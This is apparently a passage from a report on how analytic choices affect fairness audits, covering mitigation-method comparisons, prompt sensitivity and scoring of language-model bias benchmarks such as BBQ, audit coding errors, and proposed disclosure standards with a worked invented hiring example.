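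The 44 datasets also cover fewer than 44 distinct tasks, since ten are large and small versions of the same five census tasks and four are versions of German Credit. Each method contributed one model per scenario and seed, so the experiment compares single points rather than whole curves. This is good evidence that no method wins everywhere, but weaker evidence about which method would win after careful tuning for a particular task.

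### Changing the causal structure

*On the Robustness of Fairness Practices* (Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a method's effect persists when the process that produced the data changes slightly. The paper represents each dataset as a causal graph, in which an arrow means that one variable influences another. Data alone often can't determine an arrow's direction. In the Adult dataset, for example, the paper's algorithm couldn't determine the direction of the arrow between gender and occupation.

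Their test uses this ambiguity to create neighbouring datasets:

1. An algorithm infers a graph from the real data and leaves some arrows without a direction.
2. The researchers list the graphs that would fit equally well, and estimate 1,000 versions of each with slightly different strengths for the arrows.
3. They generate artificial people from these graphs and discard any who are too unlike the real data.
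4. They measure how much the mitigation method changes the difference in true-positive rates between two groups.
5. A search looks for two neighbouring datasets on which the method has conflicting effects. If it finds none within four hours, the method counts as robust in that case.

They tested two methods that adjust a finished model, using three types of model on each of five datasets. Threshold optimization, which sets separate thresholds as in Cruz and Hardt's study, was robust in 5 of the 15 combinations. Calibrated equalized odds, which tries to reduce differences in error rates while keeping scores equally meaningful across groups, was robust in 2. With logistic regression on Adult, threshold optimization narrowed the gap by 0.10 in one artificial dataset and widened it by 0.27 in another.

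A robust result in this test doesn't mean the method works. Monjezi and colleagues name four of the five robust cases for threshold optimization, and in all four the results were consistent because the method barely changed the gap, by at most 0.03 in either direction.

The failures are also hard to interpret because the search looks for the worst pair among many artificial datasets. It can find a conflict even if the method helps in nearly all of them, so 5 out of 15 is not a success rate. Monjezi and colleagues repeated their experiments 30 times, but they don't report a counterpart to the seed floor, such as how often two samples from an identical graph would conflict. When they tested another practice, dropping input variables, some conflicting pairs had the same arrows and differed only in the arrows' strength. The models also assume simple relationships and no hidden common causes.

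Cruz and Hardt's result can still be correct. They looked for a method that did better than separate thresholds, with thresholds chosen and tested on large samples from the same population, whereas Monjezi and colleagues studied how one method's effect varied when the population changed. Separate thresholds could be the best available method even if their effect has to be checked again for each new population.

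### Which groups gain and which lose

Two methods can reduce a gap by the same amount but affect the groups very differently. In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared eight methods on 44 tasks built from five tabular datasets, with different attributes and types of model. Depending on the method, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly, with a large effect, in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and the advantaged group's rate fell by a similar standard in 31.3% to 62.5%.

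Earlier studies of image and text models found that mitigation methods often narrowed gaps between groups by making results worse for the advantaged group without helping anyone else. The gap can shrink by the same amount when results improve for the disadvantaged group, so a comparison should report each group's rates.

Chen and colleagues also tried applying a leading method only to the disadvantaged group. This kept the benefits for that group without reducing the other group's, and raised the overall selection rate by an average of 0.01 compared with applying it to everyone. An employer with 1,000 applicants would hold about ten more interviews, so an employer with a fixed number of interviews couldn't use this approach.

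### Judging a comparative claim

Suppose a paper claims that X leaves a smaller gap than Y at the same accuracy. A reader can check the claim against these changes, starting with separate thresholds because they require no retraining:

| Change | Result that should survive |
|---|---|
| Set separate thresholds on X's own scores, with the same permitted gap | X is more accurate than the thresholded version |
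| Give X and Y equal tuning and the same type of model | X still leads on untouched test data |
| Use new splits and seeds | The difference within each split usually favours X, by enough to matter |
| Prepare the data in another defensible way | X still ranks above Y |
| Change the permitted gap | X leads across the range the claim covers |
| Use other datasets that fit the claim | X leads on most of them, and the paper reports the exceptions |
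| Replace the gap with each group's rates | The group that X is meant to help is better off |

After a failure, the claim often needs to be narrower. If X loses its lead in the first row, it may still produce a better predictive model. If X leads on only one dataset, the result may still be useful to someone with similar data. An employer choosing between X and Y for its own applicants needs to run both on its own data with equal care, but it doesn't need a method that wins on 44 datasets.

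## Fairness tests of language models and the wording of prompts

Unlike the classifiers discussed so far, which return a score for each person, a language model returns text. The same model may summarise a job application, answer a question about benefits or write a story, so it has no single selection rate to compare across groups. Researchers usually test it with a fixed set of questions about social groups and convert the answers into a bias score. They have to choose how to word each question and interpret each answer, choices that the earlier pipelines didn't contain.

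### Scoring one question

Parrish, Chen and colleagues created a widely used question set called *BBQ* (2021), a bias benchmark for question answering. Each item has a short story, a question and three possible answers. The story comes in an ambiguous version and a clear version. *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?* (2024) illustrates the scoring with the question "who is bad at math", and an item built around it might look like this:

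- **Ambiguous context:** A girl and a boy are talking after a maths test.
- **Clear context:** The same story, plus the information that the boy failed and the girl got the top mark.
- **Answers:** The girl, the boy, or "cannot be determined".

The correct answer is "cannot be determined" in the ambiguous context and "the boy" in the clear one. "The girl" is the stereotyped answer in both. In other clear contexts the girl is the one who fails, so the stereotyped answer is correct in about half of the clear contexts.

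Let $n$ be the number of answers that name a person and $n_s$ the number of those that fit the stereotype. In the form that *PakBBQ* (2025) gives, the scores are

$$s_{\text{clear}} = 2\,\frac{n_s}{n} - 1, \qquad s_{\text{ambiguous}} = (1-\text{accuracy})\left(2\,\frac{n_s}{n} - 1\right),$$

with each formula applied to the answers from its own type of context. Both scores range from −1 to 1, and a positive score means that the answers lean towards the stereotype. The extra factor for ambiguous contexts reflects the view that biased answers do more harm when they are more frequent.

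Researchers can apply even this short formula in different ways. Suppose a model is asked 100 ambiguous questions. The output is "cannot be determined" for 60, the stereotyped answer for 15, the opposite answer for 5, and a refusal for the other 20.

| Treatment of the 20 refusals | Accuracy | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as "cannot be determined" | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Leave them out | 0.75 | 0.125 |
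| Count them as wrong, but not in $n$ | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Count them as wrong and in $n$ | 0.60 | −0.10 |

The last row is a mistake, because a refusal does not name anyone. But a programmer could easily make this mistake by defining $n$ as every response other than "cannot be determined", which would make the model appear biased against the stereotype.

Researchers also disagree about whether low accuracy in clear contexts is a sign of bias. *BharatBBQ* (2025) treats it as one, while *Robust Bias Evaluation with FilBBQ* (2026) points out that a model can choose wrong answers that aren't biased. The score for clear contexts leaves out "cannot be determined" answers, so a model that gives that answer to 190 of 200 questions is scored on only the other ten.

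### Choices that tabular models don't have

| Choice | Possible options |
|---|---|
| Prompt wording | "Do you agree with this statement?" or "Is this a statement you agree with?" |
| Answer format | Options labelled A, B and C, or no list of options |
| Order of options | "Cannot be determined" first or last |
| Decoding settings | Always take the most probable word, or draw words at random according to their probabilities |
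| Refusals | Count as "cannot be determined", or leave out |
| Judge that reads the answers | A pattern-matching program, another language model or a person |

Decoding settings can affect fairness results because they determine how a program picks each word from the probabilities a language model computes. If "he" has a probability of 0.55 and "she" 0.45, a program that always picks the most probable word will produce "he" every time. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) found that forcing models to choose a pronoun often made bias look larger than the underlying probabilities did.

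Gao and Kreiss gave six open models prompts about people with physical attributes such as long hair, and varied whether the prompt mentioned gender and whether it contained an instruction. For most models, these changes shifted about half of the total probability from one pronoun to another on average. Prompts that looked more like a bias test produced "they" more often and "he" less often. If models respond differently to anything that resembles a test, researchers can't learn how they behave elsewhere by adding more prompts like these.

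But some of these prompts are different questions. In one version, the model had to give the word that comes to mind, and in another, the "gendered pronoun" that comes to mind. In Del Giudice and Gangestad's terms, such alternatives are non-equivalent, so a different answer is not a sign of instability.

### Twenty-two ways to present the same questions

Tang, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores*, measured how much presentation affects bias scores. They tested 13 models on BBQ and on Difference-Awareness, a benchmark that checks whether a model recognises when it should and should not treat groups differently. They combined 11 ways of presenting the answer options with two response orders, answer first or reasons first, and ran each of the 22 combinations five times.

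For each model and category of question, they computed the share of the variation in the 110 scores that came from prompt construction rather than from reruns. This share is biased upwards. If prompt construction had no effect at all, dividing 110 scores into 22 groups would still give an average share of $21/109$, or 19%. The last column applies a standard correction for this:

| Score | Median share | Corrected |
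|---|---|---|
| BBQ, clear contexts | 55% | 44% |
| BBQ, ambiguous contexts | 61% | 52% |
| Difference-Awareness, should treat groups differently | 90% | 88% |
| Difference-Awareness, should not | 85% | 81% |

Prompt construction clearly mattered, although it accounted for only about half of the variation on BBQ. These shares don't measure how far the scores moved. If a model gives nearly identical answers on every rerun, prompts will account for a high share of its variation even if they barely change its scores.

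Tang and colleagues also report ratios between the most and least biased scores. The largest ratio for GLM 4.7 Flash on BBQ was 57, for questions about physical appearance in clear contexts. The two scores were 0.122 and −0.002, so the ratio is large mainly because the second score is almost zero. For age in ambiguous contexts, the same model's scores ranged from 0.040 to 0.200, which is a larger change on a scale from −1 to 1, but the ratio is only 5.

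The extreme scores had opposite signs in four of GLM's 18 comparisons. In each case, one of the two scores was within 0.005 of zero, so these are weak examples of a reversed conclusion. Larger reversals are possible, because the published tables give only the scores furthest from and closest to zero. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the two commercial models in the study, the extreme BBQ scores never had opposite signs. Claude's score for age in ambiguous contexts ranged from 0.19 to 0.39 but always indicated the same stereotype.

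Model rankings changed more. In the four categories that Tang and colleagues plotted, models often moved between the top and bottom of the ranking. When many models score close to zero, small changes are enough to reorder them.

Some of the 22 combinations may also change the task. A model that gives its reasons first can work through the question before answering. If the prompt doesn't list the options, the model may not treat "cannot be determined" as an allowed answer. An auditor should treat at least the omission of the options as an uncertain decision and report it separately, although Tang and colleagues call these choices unrelated to fairness.

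The published scores suggest another problem, which changing the prompt would not fix. In clear contexts, all 13 models had positive scores for gender identity, and for ten of them the score closest to zero was between about 0.08 and 0.12. The sample of questions may explain this. If the stereotyped answer were correct for 55% of the clear questions, a model that answered everything correctly would score 0.10. An auditor can check for this by scoring a perfect set of answers before testing any model.

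### Observing models in conversation

Tang and colleagues propose replacing test scores with observations of how models behave in conversation. In their method, MAC-Fairness, two copies of the same model discuss a benchmark question. One copy receives an identity, for example through the instruction "You are a Black physician", and the other receives none. After each round, both see the previous answers and answer again. The main measure is how often a copy that disagreed adopts the other's answer:

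$$\lambda = \Pr(\text{current answer} = \text{other copy's previous answer} \mid \text{they previously disagreed}).$$

The researchers then change only the identity and compare the values of $\lambda$. If a model yields less often when assigned the identity of a Black physician than that of a White one, it treats the two identities differently, regardless of which answer is correct.

Researchers generated 8 million conversations with eight open models, using questions from three benchmarks. Some models held their positions more firmly when the human was assigned the identity Black, Older or Female than when the identity was White, Young or Male. This difference was statistically significant on all three benchmarks in six of the 24 combinations of model and attribute, mostly for the Ministral and Qwen models.

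A pattern that recurs across three sets of questions is less likely to come from one badly written set. But the conversations are staged, and a model's tendency to stick to its position while playing a physician is only indirect evidence of how it would treat a real patient or job applicant. With so many conversations, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

Tang and colleagues also used a single prompt format, which showed no options and asked for reasons first. They argue that the format's effect cancels out because both sides of each comparison use it. This is true if the format raises or lowers $\lambda$ equally for every identity, but not if it makes a model more sensitive to identity. Repeating the conversations in several formats would show whether this method is more stable than the tests it would replace.

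### Separating wording from reruns

Gan, Dong and Li (2026), in *BiAxisBias*, included a comparison similar to the seed floor. They tested eight models on 200 statements that express stereotypes. Their main experiment combined the statements with 401 prompt templates that varied the task, the role assigned to the model, the source of the opinion, the emotional tone and the wording. This produced $200 \times 401 \times 8 = 641{,}600$ responses.

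In a separate test, the researchers asked models whether they agreed with each statement, using five equivalent questions such as "Do you agree with this statement?" and "Taking the statement as written, do you agree with it?" The answer changed at least once for 274 of the 1,600 combinations of model and statement (17.1%).

Some answers also change when the question stays the same. Gan and colleagues set the models to choose the most probable words, but commercial services can still give different answers from call to call, possibly because of the rounding differences that Zhang and Chu studied. On a subset of 320 combinations, answers differed 6.3% of the time across three identical calls and 10.5% of the time across three different wordings. The 17.1% figure isn't comparable with either, because five questions give the answer more chances to change than three.

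When Gan and colleagues treated the 320 combinations as independent, the difference between 10.5% and 6.3% had a 95% interval of about 1 to 7 percentage points. When they accounted for all the answers coming from only eight models, the interval widened to −0.5 to 9.0 points. Rewording therefore probably has some effect beyond that of a rerun, but eight models are too few to be sure that the effect would appear in other models.

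Changing the wording moved each model's overall score by 5 to 14 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Rankings were fairly stable, and the same model had the lowest score under all five wordings.

Larger changes to the task affected the rankings more. Gan and colleagues converted the same statements into the styles of four existing benchmarks, and nine of the 28 pairs of models changed order at least once. In five of these pairs, the evidence for a reversal was stronger than sampling error alone would explain. But the conversions also altered the questions. For example, the BBQ-style version removed the option "cannot be determined", which is the correct answer to every ambiguous BBQ question.

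### Spreading a fixed number of questions

An auditor who can afford only 200 responses per model can still reduce the influence of one odd template. Gan and colleagues compared three ways of spending that budget, using 10,000 simulated audits of each kind. They measured the error against each model's average score over 360 templates:

| How the auditor uses 200 responses | Average error, in points | Pairs of models in the wrong order |
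|---|---|---|
| One template for all 200 statements | 10.63 | 20.6% |
| Random combinations of template and statement | 1.86 | 4.8% |
| A planned share for each of 18 conditions | 1.75 | 5.5% |

Random sampling did nearly as well as careful planning and required no extra responses. The reason is that a template's effect is shared by every answer it produces. If templates shift the score with variance $\tau^2$ and individual answers add variance $\sigma^2$, the squared error is roughly

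$$\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{200} \quad \text{with one template, and} \quad \frac{\tau^2+\sigma^2}{200} \quad \text{with 200 different ones.}$$

Asking more questions reduces only the second part of the first expression.

The single template does badly partly because Gan and colleagues defined the target as an average that gives every condition equal weight, including prompts that ask the model to play a military officer or adopt an indignant tone. An auditor making a claim about general behaviour across such conditions should sample widely. An employer whose software always sends the same prompt needs the score for that prompt, and an average over hundreds of others would measure something different.

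### Whether the model or the scoring changes

In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score answers. A program that looks only for "B" may mark a model wrong when it writes out the correct answer in full. A new prompt that changes how the model phrases its answers can then lower its measured accuracy, even though the answers are just as good.

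One study tested seven models with 12 prompt templates on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. On three multiple-choice benchmarks, it compared two ways of scoring answers, a common automatic method that checks the probability of each option and a language model that reads the full answer. On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates under the automatic method. The standard deviation was 0.28, compared with 0.005 when the language model judged the answers. The average correlation between model rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 with the automatic method to 0.92 with the language model as judge.

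The improvement was smaller on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, where the correlation for the same four models rose from 0.15 to only 0.50. Human readers also found that many individual answers still changed. In a sample from all six benchmarks, the answers to 73% of questions were either all correct or all incorrect across the 12 templates, compared with 52% for GPQA. Such changes can cancel out in overall accuracy, as they do in a group's selection rate.

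None of the six benchmarks measures bias. A bias score may be less stable than accuracy because it depends on a difference between small counts. If three of the 20 named answers in the example changed from stereotyped to the opposite, the bias score would fall from 0.10 to 0.04 and accuracy would stay the same.

Formatting problems may nevertheless have contributed. In Tang's results on Difference-Awareness, some scores moved by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and every such case involved Llama 3.2 (3B) or one of the two Gemma 2 models. The researchers later excluded all three from the conversation experiment because the models often needed many retries to answer in the required format.

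Scoring errors are a less likely explanation for the results of *BiAxisBias*. Its models had to write "YES" or "NO" in a labelled field, and on a sample of responses chosen to be difficult, the automatic reading of the answer agreed with the final human reading 95% of the time. Agreement on the explanations was lower, at 76%. In another part of the study, the answer and the explanation did not match in 34% of responses. In most of these, the model picked the stereotyped option but didn't endorse the stereotype in its explanation, so the result depends on which part the judge reads.

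In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) asked vision-language models whether people in photographs had wavy hair, allowing only "Yes" or "No" as answers. Llama 4 Scout was 84% accurate, but its accuracy for men and for women differed by 7.6 percentage points. This gap had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points across repeated runs. It is unlikely to come from scoring, because one-word answers are hard to misread.

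The gap could still depend on wording. LLaVA 1.6 (34B) had an accuracy gap of 21 points on the same task, although it scored 97 out of 100 for equalized odds, where 100 is perfect. A model can have the same false-positive and false-negative rates for men and women and still be less accurate for one group if it is better at recognising one type of hair and that type is more common in the other group. A new wording that made the model more likely to answer "Yes" could change the accuracy gap without making these rates any less equal.

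To separate these explanations, researchers could keep every raw answer from an experiment such as Tang's and have people read them without seeing which prompt produced them. They would then compare the human scores with the automatic ones and with identical reruns:

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The variation across prompts disappears when people score the answers | The automatic scoring caused it |
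| The human scores still vary more across prompts than across reruns | The model's answers changed |
| They vary only for certain prompts, such as those with no options | Those prompts asked a different question |

A language model could assess most of the responses if researchers first compared its judgments with people's on responses to bias questions, including refusals. Agreement on science questions isn't enough, because a model that can identify correct answers may still misclassify a description of a stereotype as an endorsement of it.

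### Errors in the robustness check

Checking a result under several prompts requires more code, which can contain errors. In *Auditing the Audit*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) documented the mistakes they made while testing whether five safety benchmarks, including BBQ, respond to the right changes. They used two open models and 200 items per benchmark.

One of their tests was meant to change the labels on the answer options, for instance from letters to numbers. The program stored the new labels where the final scoring code never read them, so every BBQ prompt in this test was identical to the original, and the score would have looked perfectly robust. An earlier check had found almost no unchanged prompts, but it had examined a different part of the code.

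Another error reversed the meaning of a score. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences in which one sentence is more stereotypical than the other. Li and colleagues' first program marked the stereotypical sentence as the correct answer, so a model that almost always preferred stereotypes scored 0.99, which made it look extremely fair.

Li and colleagues introduced a third error while fixing the first. For a test of toxic language, their new code retrieved only the 50 most probable next words. The two words it needed were usually not among them, so the code treated both as impossible and gave the same default answer. Changing the format then had exactly zero effect. They noticed the error only when they looked at the probabilities behind individual answers.

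Correct code can also give a result that is easy to misread. Swapping the social groups in BBQ questions didn't change one model's score. But the model had answered only 34% of the original questions correctly, about what random guessing among three options would achieve, so the unchanged score may not mean that the model was fair.

The paper covers a single project, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. Li and colleagues recommend that auditors publish a log of the errors they found, including what the wrong numbers looked like and how much each fix changed them. Repeating the test, as *Qistas* plans to do, wouldn't reveal such errors, because the same faulty code would reproduce them.

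Auditors can catch several of these errors by running the scoring program on invented answers before testing a real model on BBQ. In ambiguous contexts, answers that always fit the stereotype should score 1, and answers that always say "cannot be determined" should score 0. Auditors should also save the exact text that each model receives and confirm that it differs between prompts.

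## What a fairness report should contain

An auditor who has tried several prompts, seeds or ways of forming groups must decide what to report. If the employer's auditor in the invented audit publishes only the impact ratio of 0.835, readers cannot see that keeping Groups B and C apart gives 0.60. Several voluntary standards list what authors should disclose about a machine-learning result. A good test of each standard is whether a report that follows it would show readers how much the result depends on the analysis.

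### What the established standards leave out

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Other researchers have written checklists for particular fields. REFORMS (2024) covers science that uses machine learning, and TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers models that predict a patient's diagnosis or prognosis. NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, requires a completed checklist with each paper.

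| Standard | What readers learn | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Model cards | Metrics, thresholds, test data, and results for each group and combination of groups | Results with other thresholds, groups or designs |
| REFORMS | How the researchers prepared the data, chose a model and estimated uncertainty | Whether another defensible choice would change the conclusion |
| TRIPOD+AI | Performance in key subgroups with confidence intervals, any steps to improve fairness, and whether a registered plan exists | Results with other definitions of the subgroups |
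| NeurIPS checklist | Training and test details, and which sources of variation the error bars cover | Results of experiments that the authors left out |

The employer could honestly complete a model card with the ratio of 0.835, a confidence interval and a note that it merged B and C. Readers would know about the merger but not its effect. The NeurIPS checklist comes closest to revealing a search, because authors should disclose whether the project used more computing than the reported experiments. But that disclosure need not show whether the extra computing went into two failed runs or thousands of alternative models.

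*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the initial public draft of AI 800-2, guidance on testing language models from NIST, the US standards agency. The draft came out on 30 January 2026 and was open for comment until 31 March. It covers how to choose a benchmark, run it, and analyse and report the results. Its practices are voluntary and it focuses on what models can do, so it isn't a standard for fairness audits. Civil rights groups commended the effort in their *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026) and hoped to see it expanded. A companion NIST report, AI 800-3, covers statistical models for the uncertainty in benchmark scores.

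The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, still cited the January draft in its July guidance, *Best Practice* (2026). Anyone citing AI 800-2 should check for a successor under another number, because NIST has started a new series. It includes *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a November draft on a different kind of test, as SP 2400-801.

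The Network's guidance does better on the test than the older checklists. It recommends that evaluators who change their prompts or scoring rules during an evaluation record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A reader could then see, for example, that a bias score fell from 0.20 to 0.10 when the evaluators began to count refusals as "cannot be determined". But the record covers only changes that someone made, so it can't show how much the results depend on a default that nobody questioned. The guidance also excludes tests of how a model tends to behave, which would include many bias tests, and the interpretation of results.

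### Nine fields for comparing mitigation methods

Tomar proposes an Audit Disclosure Standard for audits that compare several ways of improving a model and recommend one. It has nine fields, each meant to prevent a particular mistake:

| Field | What the auditor states | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Candidate set | Every method the audit could have recommended | Mistaking a change in the list of methods for a real effect |
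| 2. Selection rule | The criterion, the permitted loss of accuracy and the tie-breaker | Reading a recommendation without its rule |
| 3. Equivalent candidates | Methods that gave identical predictions | Counting a new name for the same model as a change |
| 4. Seed floor | How often the conclusion changes in reruns with complete labels | Blaming missing labels for ordinary variation |
| 5. Available labels | The share of people with known groups, and the number unknown | Taking a claim about data quality on trust |
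| 6. Pattern of missing labels | Whether some groups lack labels more often | Assuming that every group lost labels equally |
| 7. Intersectional gaps | Gaps for combinations such as race and sex | Overlooking harm behind an improvement by race or sex alone |
| 8. Worst-group accuracy | The lowest accuracy in any group, beside overall accuracy | Mistaking a general loss for harm to one group |
| 9. Worst-off group | Which group it is, and how often that changes | Treating a shifting result as a stable one |

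Tomar knows of no existing standard that covers the third, fourth or ninth field. The first field matters because even the seed floor depends on the list of candidate methods. With three candidates instead of five, the audit's recommendation changed in 39.8% of reruns instead of 53.8%. The eighth field would show that the separate-threshold method reduced balanced accuracy across the whole population, by 5.7 points, as well as in the worst-off subgroup, by 3.2 points.

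The standard takes little work to follow. The first three fields describe the audit's rules, and the last three apply existing metrics to more groups. For the middle three, Tomar estimates that auditors need only a record of the missing labels and one rerun with a different seed. But one rerun is not enough for a single audit. It gives one pair of conclusions, so the estimated floor can only be 0 or 1, whereas five runs give ten pairs.

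A report with all nine fields could still leave out how merging groups or counting repeat applicants differently would change the results. Apart from reruns, no field covers alternative analyses, and none requires a confidence interval. The standard works best as an addition to a multiverse analysis.

### Declaring the set of analyses first

Zhang and Chu address a narrower problem, the effect of the computer arithmetic behind a finished model, but their audit stability protocol is more thorough about alternatives. It has six steps:

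1. Before scoring anyone, the auditor declares which computing configurations the audit will cover. They include the one in use, a strict 32-bit control and, where practical, a more precise 64-bit reference. The auditor also fixes the groups, tests, any survey weights and the claim.
2. For each run, the auditor checks that the computer used the declared settings, partly by comparing a test calculation with a more precise answer.
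3. The auditor scores the same people at least twice under every configuration.
4. The auditor counts the decisions that changed and records the range of each fairness measure over all runs.
5. The auditor classifies each verdict as robust if every run agrees and as configuration-dependent if they don't. A separate label shows whether sampling error leaves the verdict unsettled.
6. If a verdict depends on the configuration, the auditor either audits the one in use or requires more precise arithmetic, and reports which.

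The range in the fourth step is the stability interval. If $M_{c,r}$ is the value of a measure in run $r$ of configuration $c$, then

$$I(M) = \Big[\min_{c,r} M_{c,r},\ \max_{c,r} M_{c,r}\Big].$$

In the larger language model's employment task, the demographic parity gap was above the 0.05 limit under strict arithmetic and below it in the 8-bit version. The stability interval therefore contains the limit, and the verdict depends on the configuration. The verdict is also unsettled, because the sampling interval under strict arithmetic, 0.043 to 0.070, contains the limit too.

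The auditor declares the configurations because a company that chose them could keep only those that pass, which Zhang and Chu call "contract shopping". The auditor can't always verify the settings, so the report should mark a model's configuration as unverified when the model runs on another company's servers. Zhang and Chu themselves left out some details that their protocol requires, such as the version of the low-level software that carried out the calculations.

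The protocol fixes the groups, tests and weights, although those choices can affect the results more than the arithmetic does. When Zhang and Chu weighted their census records to represent California's population, 4 of 96 verdicts changed. An auditor could extend the protocol to such choices by declaring several ways to weight the data or count repeat applicants, running all of them and reporting the range of results.

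### Fairness Cards and Evaluation Cards

Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, propose a Fairness Card for systems that generate text, images or video. Its eight mandatory fields cover the system, its intended use, the harms considered, the groups and their combinations, the test protocol, the metrics and decision rules, any mitigation, and monitoring after release. The protocol field includes the prompts, the decoding settings, the number of samples and how refusals are treated. Academic papers can use a lighter version without the fields on deployment.

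Their case for the card includes an experiment with one language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It wrote about men and women described as Christian or Muslim, in response to four kinds of prompt. The table shows how often the output contained stereotyped keywords for the group with the highest rate:

| Prompt | Highest rate in any group |
|---|---|
| Continue a story | 23% |
| List points about a workplace incident | 13% |
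| Describe a job applicant | 6.5% |
| Write a personnel memo | 4% |

An auditor who flags any rate above 5% would pass the model on the memo prompt and flag it on the other three. The difference between the story and memo rates is too large to be sampling error, but the true memo rate could be above 5%. Each rate comes from 200 outputs, so the memo's 4% is eight outputs, with a simple 95% interval of about 2% to 8%. The prompts also set different tasks, so which of the four results matter depends on the model's intended use.

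None of the eight fields explicitly requires results from a second kind of prompt. Reporting how much the score changes with paraphrases and seeds is a separate recommendation. It should be mandatory, because otherwise a developer can describe one favourable prompt in full detail. Vladimirova and colleagues acknowledge that developers could fill in a card with cherry-picked prompts.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) relies less on the developer's cooperation. Its software collects published scores and documentation, then shows whether key settings are missing, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether scores from different sources disagree. Disagreement between sources can reveal that a score depends on the analysis even when no single report mentions it. If a developer publishes a bias score of 0.05 and an outside tester gets 0.20 with another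 prompt, readers see both scores and the difference in settings. This comparison is possible only when at least two parties have tested the same model on the same benchmark.

### A minimum report

Together, these proposals give a fairness report ten items. The claim and the list of decisions, with reasons, show what question the analysis had to answer and where the analysts could have chosen differently. The number of analyses and the distribution of their results show how much those choices mattered, and the sampling interval and seed floor give a scale for judging that variation. Naming the excluded groups shows whom the result doesn't cover. Ranking the decisions by influence shows critics where an argument could change the conclusion. The code and a list of departures from the plan let others check the rest.

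To see what such a report would look like, suppose that the 1,425 people in the invented audit apply for warehouse jobs in 2027, and that the auditor has registered the eight universes planned earlier. The example needs some further invented details. Two members of Group C withdraw before selection. Another member of C applies twice and gets an interview only the second time. Group A's selection rate stays at 0.40 in every universe. C then has the lowest impact ratio throughout:

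| | Count the first application | Count the latest application |
|---|---|---|
| Include people who withdrew | 0.60 (6 of 25 selected) | 0.70 (7 of 25) |
| Exclude people who withdrew | 0.65 (6 of 23) | 0.76 (7 of 23) |

The third planned choice, how to place people who report two groups, doesn't change C's count. They belong to C under either rule, because C is the smallest group. Each ratio in the table therefore occurs in two universes.

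The completed report could read as follows, with an asterisk on every figure newly invented for this example:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | When version 3 invites everyone who scores at least 0.5, Groups A, B and C each have an impact ratio of at least 0.8 among people applying for warehouse jobs in 2027. |
| Decisions and reasons | Varied: withdrawals, repeat applications and membership of two groups, because the claim doesn't settle them. Fixed: the model, the threshold and the three groups, because the claim names them. |
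| Number of analyses | Eight planned. Two others, labelled as unsuitable for the claim: merging B and C (0.835) and dropping C (0.85). |
| Distribution of results | Lowest ratio from 0.60 to 0.76*, below 0.8 in all eight planned analyses. |
| Sampling interval | 0.30 to 1.21 for C's ratio of 0.60, and 0.73 to 0.99 for B's ratio of 0.85. |
| Seed floor | 0*, from five runs* of version 3 with identical decisions. Retrained versions would need their own floor. |
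| Groups excluded | None. Another 40* applicants didn't state their group and are not among the 1,425. |
| Most influential decisions | Repeat applications change the ratio by 0.10 to 0.11*, withdrawals by 0.05 to 0.06*, and membership of two groups by 0*. |
| Departures from the plan | The auditor expected 2,000* applicants. |
| Code | Public, with artificial records for testing. The auditor keeps the real records. |

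The employer can't make its claim, because the plan required a ratio of at least 0.8 in all eight universes. The report doesn't establish that the software disadvantages Group C either, since the sampling interval includes 1. That interval is much wider than the range from 0.60 to 0.76, so the employer would learn more from additional applicants in Group C than from debating repeat applications.

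The report should disclose the two unsuitable analyses, even though both gave results above 0.8 that someone might misuse. Leaving them out would misstate how many analyses the auditor ran. Explaining why 0.835 doesn't test the claim will also make it easier to correct anyone who later quotes that figure.

### Versions for smaller budgets

A small organisation can complete much of this report without training any new models. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson and colleagues describe four levels of effort, which allow increasingly complete reports:

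| Level of effort | What the report can contain |
|---|---|
| Think through the decisions and their alternatives | The claim, the decisions with reasons, the excluded groups and a sampling interval for the existing result |
| Evaluate one finished model in several ways | Also the distribution of results across evaluation decisions, and which of those decisions matter most |
| Train a sample of the possible designs, for example 1% | Also a rough distribution across designs, and the design decisions with the largest effects |
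| Train every listed design | Also the complete distribution, including rare combinations |

The second level is enough for the employer, whose auditor can compute all eight ratios in a spreadsheet. A developer who claims that a new training method is fairer needs at least the third level and training runs with several random seeds.

If a developer can do only ten training runs, a reasonable plan is to retrain the chosen design with five seeds and use the other five runs to test alternatives to the most doubtful decisions, changing one at a time. This would miss choices that matter only in combination, so the report should describe it as a check of single changes. A developer who can't retrain at all should write "not measured" for the seed floor, because a blank entry could look like a floor of zero.

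### Cost, secrecy and readers' time

Computing is often a minor cost when the model is already trained. Zhang and Chu scored people with a language model of 4 billion parameters on a rented processor. Strict 32-bit arithmetic cost about $42 per million decisions, compared with $10 for a faster setting. At the strict rate, one run on the employer's 1,425 applicants would cost about six cents, not counting the time to load the model. The strict rate for the 24-billion-parameter model was nearly ten times as high, but a run on these applicants would still cost less than a dollar. The larger expense is the staff time needed to find the analytic decisions, justify the options and check the code. A multiverse of designs needs more computing, because every universe requires training another model.

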